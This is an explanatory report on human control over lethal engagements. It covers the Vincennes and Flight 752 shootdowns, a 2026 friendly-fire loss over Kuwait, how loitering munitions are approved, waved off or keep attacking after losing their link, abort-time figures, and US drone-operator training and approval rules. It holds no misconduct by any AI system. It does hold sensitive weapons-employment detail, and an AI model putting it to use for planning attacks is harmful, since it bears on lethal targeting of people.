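### USS Vincennes and the computer that was right

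On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which also had Aegis, shot down Iran Air flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which used the ship's recordings to compare what the system had measured with what the crew had reported.

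In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer gave the crews a wrong label, but on Vincennes the ship's computer correctly showed an aircraft that was climbing and answering with a civilian code. A sailor, however, reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That code probably came from a military aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Others then reported that the contact was descending towards the ship. One sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it, and the flight had also left late. Someone called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged this by raising a hand.

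Fogarty's inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led some of the crew to distort the data without knowing it. After the false F-14 report, these crew members interpreted later information to fit the attack they expected, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment".

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He told the commander of US forces in the Gulf that he intended to fire, and the commander agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first. The ship broadcast several warnings, but the airliner's pilots either did not hear them or did not realise they were meant for them. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but let it come to about half that distance.

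Many critics of automatic fire would ask for the same precautions of a second officer's consent, a warning and a delay, but all three rested on the same false report. The superior had no separate view of the aircraft and approved what Rogers had described to him. A second approval adds little protection if both people depend on the same source.

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used and the little time he had. The investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown applied a stricter test, judging the captain's decision against the "totality of information available" to him. Rogers might have fared worse under that test, since his ship had recorded the airliner's true altitude. But Gettysburg's equipment had been failing for weeks, which gave its captain time to find out, whereas Rogers had a few minutes to notice that his sailors were misreading a system that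 worked.

An automatic rule that allowed fire only at descending aircraft with no civilian code might have done better than the crew of Vincennes did in 1988. But the same kind of rule on Gettysburg would have relied on the ship's faulty identification equipment. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the 2024 shootdown puzzling partly because Gettysburg's sensors and data links were so much more advanced than those on Vincennes. These systems were of little use to the crew, who did not know which of them had stopped working.

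### Flight 752 and the missing clearance

Early on 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 just after it left Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people aboard died. Iran had launched ballistic missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected an American counter-attack, but it had kept its airspace open to airliners.

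In its 2021 final report, Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board traced the mistake to a series of errors at a mobile short-range launcher. The crew had moved the launcher that night and failed to realign it correctly with north. Its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport looked like a low target approaching the capital.

The operator detected the aircraft and tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without a reply about 45 seconds after first detecting the aircraft, and again about 30 seconds later. Under Iranian procedure, an operator who could not reach the centre and had no order to fire was not allowed to fire.

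That rule was stricter than American doctrine, which lets a unit that has lost its links fire under its last orders. It was also the right rule that night, because air traffic controllers had cleared the departure with the military, so someone on the other end of the broken link could have told the operator what he was looking at. The rule failed because only the operator's obedience enforced it, and he believed that a cruise missile was about to strike Tehran.

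A launcher could require a release code from headquarters before it fires, which would have made the clearance impossible to skip. But an enemy could then disable the launcher by jamming its radio links, which helps explain why armed forces might prefer to trust a trained operator. The better choice depends on what other aircraft are nearby. Near a working civilian airport, a battery that cannot fire for a few minutes usually does less harm than one whose crew fires without clearance.

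The Iranian account calls for some caution because the board had to rely on Iran's armed forces for what happened at the launcher. Canada's Transportation Safety Board said the final report described the sequence of events without explaining the underlying reasons. For instance, outsiders do not know how well the operator had been taught the rule he broke, or whether his superiors had ever tested it in a drill.

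### Three American jets over Kuwait

Another serious but much less documented case occurred during the 2026 war with Iran. Three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, local time, while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six aviators ejected and survived. In a statement the same day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM attributed the losses to mistaken fire by Kuwaiti air defences and said Kuwait had acknowledged the incident.

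*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service still counted the three US F-15Es as friendly-fire losses in data that reached the press in September. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also described the shootdowns as a Kuwaiti mistake, and reported that Iran shot down one of the three pilots again about a month later.

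Who fired, and with what, is less certain. Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that one or more Kuwaiti fighters had launched the missiles (Ryan, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*). The Wall Street Journal's sources described a single F/A-18 that may have launched three missiles while responding to activity in the area, as Iranian drones were reportedly entering Kuwaiti airspace. The newspaper relied on three people who knew the early findings, and Reuters could not confirm the story, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. US officials had not confirmed it when Ryan wrote.

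If a fighter shot down the aircraft, as one account claims, its pilot made the same mistake three times with no automatic launcher involved. It would still be unclear whether the pilot identified the targets alone or followed a ground controller's instructions. For now, the case shows only that allied forces can still destroy three friendly aircraft in one morning.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out the Kuwaiti case, because almost every entry would read "not established".

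| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Flight 752, 2020 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Captain ordered the launch | Operator launched from his own console | Firing mode not public, but investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision |
| Who decided | Captain, with his superior's agreement | Operator alone | Captain, whom the admiral's staff could have overruled |
| Time available | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | About 45 seconds from detection to first launch | No public figure, but enough according to investigators |
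| Information missing | True height and code, which the ship's own system had recorded | True direction of the target, and any reply from the coordination centre | Reliable identification replies, and the fact that jets were still in the air |
| Rule broken or followed | Captain got agreement and gave warnings as told | Operator broke the ban on firing without clearance | Key sailors did not carry out required steps |

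Missing information explains the pattern better than lack of time. Each time, someone nearby or a device had the information that would have saved the aircraft, but it reached the person who fired too late or not at all. The decision over Tehran was the shortest, but the captain of Vincennes had nearly four minutes, and the investigators thought that Gettysburg and its strike group had enough time.

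These shootdowns had different causes, so they call for different remedies. On Vincennes, a display that showed the aircraft's change in altitude next to its label might have exposed the false report. The Iranian operator needed a working radio or the discipline to wait. Gettysburg's captain needed someone to tell him that his identification equipment was unreliable, and the strike group needed a watch officer who would say "hold fire" without first being certain. A second person's approval would have helped only if that person had known something the first did not.

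### Decisions not to fire leave few traces

These cases are a skewed sample, since a decision not to fire rarely leads to an inquiry. Human judgement may have prevented dozens of mistaken shots for every one that became public, and the records of Vincennes, flight 752 and Gettysburg could not show it. The cases show that a human decision can fail, but not how often it fails or whether an automatic mode would fail more often.

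There are some documented cases of officers declining to fire. The best example comes from the morning of the Vincennes shootdown, when the nearby frigate USS Sides tracked the same airliner. Vincennes had labelled the contact an F-14, but the captain of Sides, David Carlson, judged from context that it was no threat despite the label, which he did not need to disprove. He considered that the aircraft would not pass close to his ship, that it was not using an attack radar, and that F-14s posed little danger to ships. Carlson's task was easier because gunboats were not attacking him.

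Carlson's caution did not help the passengers because he did not challenge the cruiser in time. He later said he had assumed that the more advanced ship must know something he didn't. Thirty-six years later, the Navy found nearly the same weakness in the Truman's strike group, where people with the right information did not press it on the ship that was firing.

Fogarty's team also counted about 150 radio challenges that US ships in the region made to aircraft in the month before the shootdown, none of which ended in a shot. This gives some idea of how often crews met an uncertain contact and held fire, but a challenge is a routine warning, and most of the aircraft were probably never close to being shot at.

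The crew of the Gettysburg targeted the third Super Hornet but did not fire, and the published accounts give no reason. A sailor may have recognised the jet, or the calls to stop may have got through. In the 2003 war in Iraq, the clearest refusal came from the Patriot crew that held fire despite orders to launch, though that account relies on a journalist's unnamed sources.

Counts of mistaken shootdowns can also leave out people's mistaken decisions to fire when the missile misses. Business Insider reported that in February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone by mistake, and that its missiles failed to reach the drone because of a fault in the ship's radar system. The first official statement on the Gettysburg incident mentioned only the jet that the ship had shot down, and the Navy confirmed the near miss of the second jet in its release a year later.

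Holding fire can also get people killed, and the public tends to hear about it when it does. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark did not fire at an Iraqi jet approaching it in the Gulf, and the jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Rogers and every other captain in the region knew about the Stark, and it very likely influenced how they judged unidentified aircraft a year later.

To measure what a human decision adds, a navy would need to count how often a crew changed a contact from hostile to friendly before firing, and how often the change was right. The data probably exist, because Aegis ships record their tracks, and Fogarty's team used such recordings to reconstruct the last minutes of flight 655 second by second. Gettysburg's strike group had faced many real missiles and drones among its own returning jets, so one such deployment could supply many decisions to check.

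## How can an operator approve or abort a loitering munition's attack?

The captain of USS Gettysburg fired at two jets that he knew only as contacts on a display, whereas the operator of a camera-guided loitering munition usually sees the target on video. Many models also have a wave-off, a command that breaks off the attack after the final dive has begun, so the operator decides both whether to approve the attack and whether to let it continue. The chance to abort lasts only seconds and depends on a working radio link. Some munitions carry no camera and can attack without an operator's approval.

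### From launch to impact

Suppose a patrol wants to attack a machine-gun team behind a ridge with a Switchblade 300, a 1.7-kilogram American munition that fits in a backpack. Most public details of the weapon come from its maker, AeroVironment, rather than from independent tests.

Before launch, the patrol chooses the area to search and the target to look for, within the authority its commander has given it. This planning may be short, because one soldier can prepare the weapon in under two minutes, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2024).

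On the way, an onboard computer flies the aircraft. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) quotes an AeroVironment executive as saying that the operator only indicates what the camera should look at, and the aircraft steers itself there. The operator can still change the route or search somewhere else.

While the munition is over the target area, the operator has time to look, but less if the target is farther away. AeroVironment claims in its *SB400 Datasheet* (2025) that the newer and larger Switchblade 400 can circle for 27 minutes when the target is 20 kilometres away and for 15 minutes at 35 kilometres, so a commander who assigns the more distant target cuts the time for checking it by almost half. The Switchblade 600, which carries an anti-armour warhead, can circle a target several times to confirm it, according to Army Technology's *Switchblade tactical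 missile system*.

The operator gives the main approval by tapping the target on a tablet. Software then tracks the target, even if it moves. The operator can also choose the angle of attack and the point at which the warhead detonates.

During the dive, the operator can wave the munition off and later "recommit" it to attack again. A wave-off uses up battery time but not the weapon, so an operator who has doubts has less reason to continue than an air defence crew whose own base is under attack. The patrol can usually try again, unless the machine gun is already firing at it.

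One operator can also hand control to another during flight. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025) lists a range of more than 60 kilometres, or more than 100 with a handover. The person who approves the target may then be someone who did not launch the weapon or hear the original briefing. An investigator would need to know exactly when the handover took place.

### Who selects the target?

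The operator of a Switchblade selects the target, but software increasingly suggests it. AeroVironment claims that its newest models can detect and classify people, vehicles and vessels by themselves, even with poor communications, according to Seapower's *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munitions*. An operator who taps on a box drawn by the software is still approving the attack, but is at risk of the automation bias found in some of the experiments with target recommendations. Unlike a Patriot crew, the operator has a live picture to check the suggestion against.

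The crew of a Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), makes almost all its decisions before launch. The crew chooses the area where the Harpy will circle and the radio frequencies of the radars it should look for. The Harpy flies there, listens for radars on those frequencies and dives onto one it finds. IAI claims that the Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours, so the crew could wait that long after launch to learn which radar it will hit, or whether it will hit one.

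The Harpy can break off an attack and return to circling if the target radar's signal disappears, rather than on a command from the person who launched it. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang reportedly does the same, and its developers claim that it can fly another 500 kilometres while waiting for the radar to come back on, according to *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023). An enemy soldier can therefore stop the attack by switching off the radar, but an ambulance parked beside the radar would not stop it.

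IAI developed a data link for the Harpy in the early 2000s so that an operator could designate targets remotely. Crews can also program the newer Harpy NG to attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen area if it does not find its main target. Someone has to make that choice before launch, and a crew that checks the main target carefully could easily give the backup less thought.

IAI's Harop, which it first showed in 2009, has a camera and a two-way data link. Bode and Watts identify four points at which its operator can exercise control:

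1. Choosing the launch site and the area where the munition circles.
2. Changing its route or moving it to another area during the flight.
3. Inspecting the target on video before authorising the attack.
4. Waving the munition off if the situation on the ground changes.

This sequence relies on IAI's description. The company also advertises the Harop for "autonomous platform operation", and Bode and Watts could not verify when armies run the Harpy or the Harop in autonomous or manual mode. Public accounts of the smaller Mini Harpy are clearer about the choice between modes. It can reportedly home on a radar by itself, or an operator can use its camera to guide it onto a target that emits no signal. Whether the weapon counts as autonomous would then depend on which sensor the crew chooses.

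### What happens when the data link fails?

Hills, distance and jamming can cut the link between operator and munition. AeroVironment says the Switchblade 400's link has a range of 25 to 40 kilometres, but that the weapon can attack at more than 65 kilometres if control is handed over. The soldiers who launched it cannot abort the attack once it is beyond the range of their own link, so someone closer to the munition has to be in control.

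The consequences depend on who selects the target and on whether the operator has already done so.

| Design | Link fails before the operator selects a target | Link fails during the final dive |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions | No approved target to attack | Could keep pursuing the selected target, with no chance of a wave-off |
| Harop, guided by camera | Operator cannot see or choose a target | Probably continues, since IAI says the munition tracks the selected target itself |
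| Mini Harpy, homing on radar | Can probably attack anyway | Probably continues unless the radar goes silent |
| Harpy | Can attack anyway, since it needs no link | Continues unless the radar goes silent |

The Switchblade entry comes from Just Security. The two "probably" entries, for Harop and Mini Harpy attacks in the final dive, are inferences from how the makers describe the guidance. The Mini Harpy's ability to attack before anyone selects a target is also an inference, based on its reported autonomous mode.

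An army might want a munition that continues its attack after losing contact, because it is hard to stop by jamming. But once contact is lost, the operator can't abort the attack if a civilian walks up to the target. A munition that breaks off whenever the link drops avoids this problem, but the enemy could defeat the attack with any jammer near the target. Ideally, a commander would set the behaviour for each mission, since breaking off makes more sense in a town and continuing makes more sense against a tank in an empty field.

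Under Department of Defense rules, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must end the attack or request further input from its operator. If its communication link is down, it cannot receive that input and must end the attack.

Losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule, because a Switchblade that loses contact halfway down may still hit the selected truck at the intended time and place. The directive also permits fire-and-forget missiles, so it does not require that every weapon be recallable. The rule would apply if the truck drove out of the approved area during the dive, but the munition could comply only if its software stored the area's boundary and could determine the munition's position. A jammer that also blocks satellite navigation could prevent it from determining that position.

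The directive is stricter about operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators must be able to stop an attack in time even when jamming or poor communications cause a failure. A munition operating near enemy jammers does not meet that description if its operator can wave it off only by radio. A munition that broke off automatically when it lost the link would come closer, but an autonomous munition built to attack would still need the senior review.

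AeroVironment has patented another way to abort without a link. *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* (Miralles, 2015) describes an aircraft that returns from homing to searching when the operator signals it or when its own software detects that the scene has changed. A later patent with the same title (2023) claims a version in which onboard processing triggers the change of course. If this worked, a munition could turn away from a car when a second car pulled up beside it, even under jamming.

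A patent does not show that any fielded Switchblade does this. Detecting a change in the picture is also much easier than judging whether it matters. Smoke or a passing shadow could cause a needless abort, but a family already in the car when the dive began would not trigger one, because the picture would not change.

### How many seconds does an operator have to abort?

Terminal guidance is automatic steering in the last part of the flight. A munition steered by hand will probably miss if the operator stops steering, but once terminal guidance takes over, it will probably hit unless the operator intervenes. The operator's role then changes from consenting to the attack to being able to veto it, usually at the start of the dive, when little time is left.

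A munition also needs room to turn away from its target. Another patent in the same family, *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, describes an aircraft that keeps an escape path outside a "closed maneuver limit cone" while it homes on the target. Inside that cone, the aircraft can no longer turn sharply enough to miss. As a rough illustration, a munition flying at 45 metres a second with an assumed turning force of twice gravity follows a curve with a radius of about 100 metres. It needs about 45 metres, or one second, to shift its path sideways by 10 metres. A real design also needs time for the radio signal to arrive and the controls to respond.

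The US Army's programme for small loitering munitions bought mostly the Switchblade 300. Operators had to be able to wave the weapon off until four seconds before impact, and the warhead had to disarm automatically, according to requirements reproduced in GlobalSecurity.org's *Switchblade*. The Army's goal was the same as its minimum, so it did not ask manufacturers for a later cut-off.

The same requirements state how far away an operator must be able to recognise a person or a vehicle. Dividing these distances by the munition's speed shows how much time an operator might have. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2025) gives a dash speed of 161 kilometres an hour, or 44.7 metres a second. If the munition dives at that speed, it covers about 179 metres in the last four seconds, when a wave-off may no longer work.

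| What the operator has to recognise | Distance | Seconds to impact | Seconds left to wave off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person by day, minimum requirement | 250 m | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| A person by day, goal | 500 m | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| A vehicle at night, minimum requirement | 200 m | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| A person at night, goal | 250 m | 5.6 | 1.6 |

An operator who first recognises a bystander at 250 metres has 1.6 seconds to understand the picture, decide and press the command. Any delay in the video or radio signal shortens that time. At the weapon's cruise speed of 101 kilometres an hour, the operator would have about 4.9 seconds, but the target would also have more time to move or shoot back.

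These figures probably understate the camera's performance, because the recognition distances are minimum standards from an earlier stage of the programme and AeroVironment describes the current sensors as high-resolution. But they may also understate the munition's speed, because a steep dive can be faster than level flight. In a well-run attack, the operator identifies the target while the munition is circling, so the last seconds matter mainly for noticing changes on the ground.

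Someone running at 4 metres a second covers 16 metres in the last four seconds before impact. A child who runs out of a doorway that far from the target could reach it after the cut-off, when nobody can stop the attack. Being able to wave off an attack therefore does not make it safe to attack wherever civilians might appear. Before the dive, an operator has to judge who could reach the target within the next several seconds, including people the camera cannot see.

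Heavier munitions may leave operators less room to abort. The Switchblade 600 has a dash speed of 185 kilometres an hour, according to Army Technology, and at that speed would cover about 206 metres in four seconds. It is unclear whether it has the same four-second cut-off, since that requirement came from the programme for the smaller weapon.

### What the survey of 24 munitions found

Bode and Watts made the broadest independent comparison of these designs to find out whether loitering munitions had already changed what armed forces accept as human control over an attack. Their sample covers 24 munitions from companies in ten countries, including eight from Israel and four from the United States.

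The 24 weapons were not chosen at random, so the counts describe only these weapons and not the world's arsenals. The sample includes weapons from established makers and from newer ones such as Turkey's STM, weapons that had seen combat, and a few that never entered service. It leaves out Iran's Shahed-136 and munitions used by armed groups, partly because there was too little public information about their automation.

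For each munition, the researchers recorded what the software does in navigation and attack, and what the operator does. They looked first to manufacturers and defence ministries, then to the trade press, other catalogues and social media. Native speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian material. The researchers had not used the weapons or watched tests, and they warn that a weapon's technical abilities do not show how an army uses it.

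Manufacturers' descriptions can also mislead. The Israeli company Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says it strikes targets that an operator has designated, which would make it semi-autonomous under the American definitions. A company may stress autonomy to customers and human control to diplomats, so counting advertised features can overstate or understate how autonomous weapons are.

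With those limits, the main counts were:

- All 24 appeared to have some automated or autonomous navigation.
- At least eight appeared to have software that recognises targets or objects.
- Fourteen could carry a fragmentation warhead, which is meant for use against people.
- Most makers advertised a human in the loop, and a majority of the weapons reportedly had an abort function.

Bode and Watts conclude that automation has already reduced the quality of human control over particular attacks, mainly because operators can launch many of these munitions without knowing exactly where or when they will strike. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, makes a similar point about autonomous weapons in general. Bode and Watts also worry that soldiers close to the fighting may accept the software's suggestions without enough thought, as Patriot crews did in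 2003.

They are also concerned about one person supervising many weapons. WB Group, a Polish company, claims that a single operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. If ten munitions began their final dives together and each left the operator 1.6 seconds to spot a bystander, the operator could check perhaps one of the ten video feeds properly and would not be in a position to use the abort function on the other nine.

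The claim that operators' control has declined is harder to establish than the counts, because the survey compares weapons but does not measure how much control operators had in earlier years. The Harpy, one of the oldest in the sample, selects its individual target itself, while most newer designs have a camera and rely on a person to approve the target. On that measure, control has increased since the 1990s. Bode and Watts themselves recommend that states keep "the current standard" of direct human assessment of each target, which implies that it still largely exists.

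Their argument is stronger about what the weapons attack and where. The early munitions targeted radars, which are relatively easy to recognise by their signals and are often military. Newer ones also target vehicles and people, and makers advertise several for fighting in cities. As with ballistic missiles, a decision made in advance to attack radars largely settles whether to attack each one, but a decision to attack "men with rifles" does not, because they may include police officers or surrendering soldiers. Newer munitions therefore need more human judgement than the Harpy did, even if their operators already exercise more.

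Some loitering munitions may have autonomous abilities that go unused. An AeroVironment official told the Associated Press that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". If that is right, whether an operator must approve an attack depends on settings and orders, as it reportedly does with Anduril's Altius drones. Outsiders would struggle to notice if approval were no longer required, because the munition would look the same and would destroy itself in the attack. This is partly why the evidence from combat is patchy.

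Bode and Watts published the survey with Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for limits on such weapons. They call for a binding treaty, limits on how long and over how wide an area a munition may search, and bans on using machine learning for targeting and on using loitering munitions as autonomous weapons in populated areas. They also want munitions to deactivate or destroy themselves in some situations. A limit on search time would affect the Harpy far more than the Switchblade, whose battery already limits its search to minutes.

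They also urge states to publish more about how operators control these munitions and what training they receive. The most useful disclosure about the wave-off would be test results showing how often operators managed to abort when a bystander appeared late in the dive, with and without jamming.

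## Who may order a loitering munition strike, and what training is required?

In US forces, a commander has the authority to approve a strike and may delegate it to a subordinate. Army doctrine does not define what that subordinate must know when the target appears on a drone's video. This gap matters more now that small armed drones are reaching infantry squads. The Marine Corps and the Army have set up courses for the pilots, but the published requirements mostly cover flying and explosives, with little on deciding whether to strike.

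Many of the new weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed and usually steers the drone into the target by hand.

### Approval between the brigade and the squad

The Army plans to spread its loitering munitions across several levels of command. The larger Switchblade 600 gives brigades a longer reach, while the Switchblade 300 lets smaller units attack armour without waiting for their battalion's fire, according to Army Recognition. The level that owns a munition does not always approve its use.

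Approval for an artillery strike traditionally passes through several people, each of whom knows something the others don't. Alexei Hoffman, a former US Army forward observer, describes the sequence in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The observer sees a target and sends a request. A fire support officer compares it with the plans of friendly units, an airspace cell checks that no aircraft is in the way, and a commander or delegate approves the shot.

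In the summer of 2023, Hoffman watched two Ukrainian soldiers do all this in about ninety seconds. One flew a drone while the other checked for friendly troops and corrected the artillery's aim. American units are moving toward a similar process with Project Shrike, software that drafts a request for fire from a drone's video so that a soldier only has to accept or reject it. Soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division have used it at a training centre.

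Hoffman complains that the Army has not defined what the soldier who presses "accept" must be able to judge. The Army's manual for observers has allowed them to direct artillery by drone since 2017, but the passage is four sentences long and creates no qualification. A soldier must be a certified terminal attack controller to clear a strike aircraft to release its weapons, but a commander who wants to delegate approval to someone watching a drone feed has no equivalent certificate to check.

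Hoffman proposes a new qualification, the "unmanned fires observer". An article in Small Wars Journal instead argues for an armed drone unit at battalion level, so that rifle companies can get strikes without operating the weapons themselves. The U.S. Army's *Infantry Doctrine Proposal* would give each rifle company a drone section that works like its mortar section, so the company commander would assign its tasks.

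When the Army announced an overhaul of its drone doctrine in March 2026, its manual on the tactical use of small drones was still forthcoming, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’*. The manual may fill part of the gap, although Hoffman notes that the announcement did not mention fire support.

### What Hegseth changed in July 2025

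On 10 July 2025 Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memorandum that moved several decisions about drones weighing up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) down the chain of command. He wanted every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026.

- Colonels, Navy captains and their equivalents may buy, test and train with small drones. They may not delegate this power further.
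- The same officers may grant a drone "authority to operate". The phrase sounds like permission to strike, but it only approves the use of the system.
- Each military department sets its own training for small-drone operators, because Hegseth ordered the Joint Chiefs' chairman to exempt these drones from the joint minimum standards.
- The boards that review requests to arm small drones must respond within 30 days.

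The memorandum sets no rule on who may order an attack and leaves Directive 3000.09 unchanged. Colonels may test small autonomous drones only if the drones are non-lethal and the setting is controlled, so they cannot use the memorandum to field a drone that chooses whom to attack.

The plans for software are harder to reconcile with the directive. Hegseth wants units to update a drone's software within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and quick approval by a commander, and to retrain its models every night on the day's data. That check may find malicious code, but it won't show whether the latest training has made the software more likely to mistake an ambulance for an army truck.

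The Marine Corps applied the memorandum four months later in its *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* (2025). Under this policy, a colonel who approves a drone with prohibited foreign parts may be held responsible for breaking the law. The policy does not cover responsibility for what a drone hits.

### Five weeks to become a Marine attack drone operator

In September 2025 the Marine Corps began giving units the Neros Archer, an FPV attack drone, although it had not yet approved any training for lethal use. The manufacturer taught the first instructors in five-day courses that covered operation, safety and teaching but not tactics. Units that wanted to carry out live strikes had to request a waiver each time, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Guidance for the Fielding of the Neros Archer* (2025).

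In December the U.S. Marine Corps replaced this arrangement with six pilot courses, which it set out in *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2025).

| Course | Length | Main entry requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Basic drone operator | 10 days, 80 hours | Online basic qualification and 20 hours on a simulator |
| Attack drone operator | 15 days, 120 hours | Basic operator certificate |
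| Payload specialist, who arms the drone | 5 days, 40 hours | None beyond being a Marine |
| Attack drone instructor | 10 days, 80 hours | Operator and payload certificates, 100 simulator hours and 25 hours of live flight |
| Payload specialist instructor | Still in development | Payload certificate |
| Attack drone leader | 2 days, 16 hours | Rank of sergeant or above |

A Marine from any trade can become an attack drone operator after 200 hours of courses and 20 hours on a simulator. The certificate covers drones, such as the Archer, that units acquire outside the regular procurement programmes. The service planned to add training for its purpose-built loitering munitions later.

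The requirements do not include a minimum number of attacks with live explosives. The definition of an attack drone also covers drones that carry an approved training substitute for the warhead, so it is unclear whether every operator has to destroy a target with a live warhead.

They also do not mention the law of war, rules of engagement or breaking off an attack. Instructors may still cover these subjects, because the detailed course material is on a restricted military site and operators must also follow a separate pamphlet on using attack drones. But there is no public evidence that a Marine must abort an attack correctly to earn the certificate. For most students, the published condition is completing the course under a certified instructor.

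The 1st Marine Division expects students on its 15-day *Attack Drone Operators Course* at Camp Pendleton, California, to maintain an average of 80 per cent. If target identification made up a tenth of the grade, a student could score nothing on it and still average 81 per cent by scoring 90 per cent on everything else. The division does not publish how it weights its grades.

The course for leaders teaches sergeants and officers to fit attack drones into a unit's plan. It is less than a tenth as long as the pilot's course, even though these leaders may well supervise the pilot. Their experience with other weapons makes up for some of the difference, but it probably does not teach them how little a pilot can see through the goggles in the last second of a dive.

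The Marine Corps had to expand attack drone training quickly. According to Seapower's *Marine Corps Launches New Drone Training Program*, two early events certified 19 operators and a third in November 2025 added 14, while the service aimed to equip all its infantry and reconnaissance battalions with FPV attack drones by May 2026. The Corps authorised seven organisations to run the courses, and they did not all keep to the same standard. The 1st Marine Division, for example, lists two basic drone qualifications as entry requirements, where the service-wide rules require the ten-day basic course.

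In July 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps created a group at Twentynine Palms, California, to standardise courses and instructor qualifications. The group's tasks still included making the pilot courses permanent, according to the Corps' *Establishment of the Marine Corps Robotics Integration Group (MCRIG)* (2026).

### Twelve live attacks at Fort Rucker

The U.S. Army teaches armed drone operators in a three-week course at Fort Rucker, Alabama. Students spend 20 to 25 hours on a simulator before they fly, a threshold the Army took from interviews with allied forces. Staff from the Army's artillery and air defence centre also teach them how drones fit in with other fire support. This is more relevant to who approves a strike than anything in the Marine pilots' published requirements.

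Herlick (2026) reports in *Fort Rucker's Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course ramps up tactical drone training* that in July 2026 the course raised the number of live engagements from five to twelve and added a final exercise in close-quarters fighting. The extra engagements give students more practice at hitting targets. They would also test judgement if instructors sometimes sent a dummy civilian into the target area while the drone was diving and failed any student who continued the attack, but the Army's public accounts of the course do not mention such a test.

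The course runs only six times a year, so most soldiers who receive a drone will have to learn in their own units. Colonel Nick Ryan, who directs the Army's drone transformation, told reporters that drones would become common equipment and that soldiers would probably need "a little bit extra specialized training" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He said elsewhere that a soldier needs "a much higher level of skill and training" for armed FPV drones that must hit a precise point (Breaking Defense, *Training, logistics and property accountability*).

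### Who gives the order in Ukraine?

Ukrainian units divide the decision to strike in different ways. In one arrangement, the operator of a reconnaissance drone finds a target and tells a duty officer, who orders a separate pilot to attack it. A Ukrainian drone operator described this arrangement in October 2024, according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional debate. The article's author considers it the right model but calls it the exception, because it breaks down when fighting is fast or an unplanned target appears.

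In the drone crews that CSIS describes, a commander likewise decides whether to attack. The pair Hoffman watched were much more independent, although they were directing artillery rather than flying a munition into the target.

None of these accounts cites a Ukrainian order requiring a person to confirm every strike, or gives an official syllabus or minimum number of hours for pilots. They describe what some units do, which is weaker evidence than a rule an investigator could hold a unit to.

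Some evidence suggests that a person does not always confirm the target. The Cove reports that in May 2025 Ukraine's digital ministry confirmed the combat use of AI-guided drones that launch from larger carrier drones, then identify, select and attack targets on their own. If so, the carrier's crew may make the last human decision before releasing the drones. The claim is second-hand and conflicts with the CSIS finding that nobody has fielded a completely autonomous drone. It may therefore describe software that chooses targets only within limits an operator has already set.

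### A squad with a drone and a crew with a command post

A Marine with a drone and a Patriot operator both have seconds or minutes to decide whether to fire, but they know different things and have different people to ask.

| | Marine attack drone operator | Patriot console operator |
|---|---|---|
| Initial specialist training | 25 days of courses, plus simulator time | 20 weeks for enlisted soldiers |
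| Later tests | No test of the whole team in the published requirements | Yearly graded crew tests, and outside evaluators before overseas missions |
| View of the target | Live video | A symbol with speed, height and identification replies |
| Second opinion | Perhaps a squad leader, if the video is shared | A tactical control officer in the next seat, and a battalion command post when the links work |
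| Permission to fire | Whatever the commander has delegated | Usually an order from above for aircraft |

Drone pilots' shorter training is partly reasonable, since a small drone is a much simpler machine than an air defence battery. It is less reasonable as preparation for deciding whether to attack, because a drone pilot may have to tell a soldier from a farmer, while a Patriot crew mostly has to sort aircraft and missiles.

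Staff in a command post may know a lot that a drone pilot doesn't. Hoffman points out that the video doesn't show the next battalion's plan, a helicopter that took off 20 minutes ago or a patrol that moved without reporting its new position. A staff officer with that information could prevent an attack on friendly troops, even though the pilot can see the target's actions better. But a command post does not guarantee a better decision, as the 2003 shootdown of Lieutenant White's jet showed.

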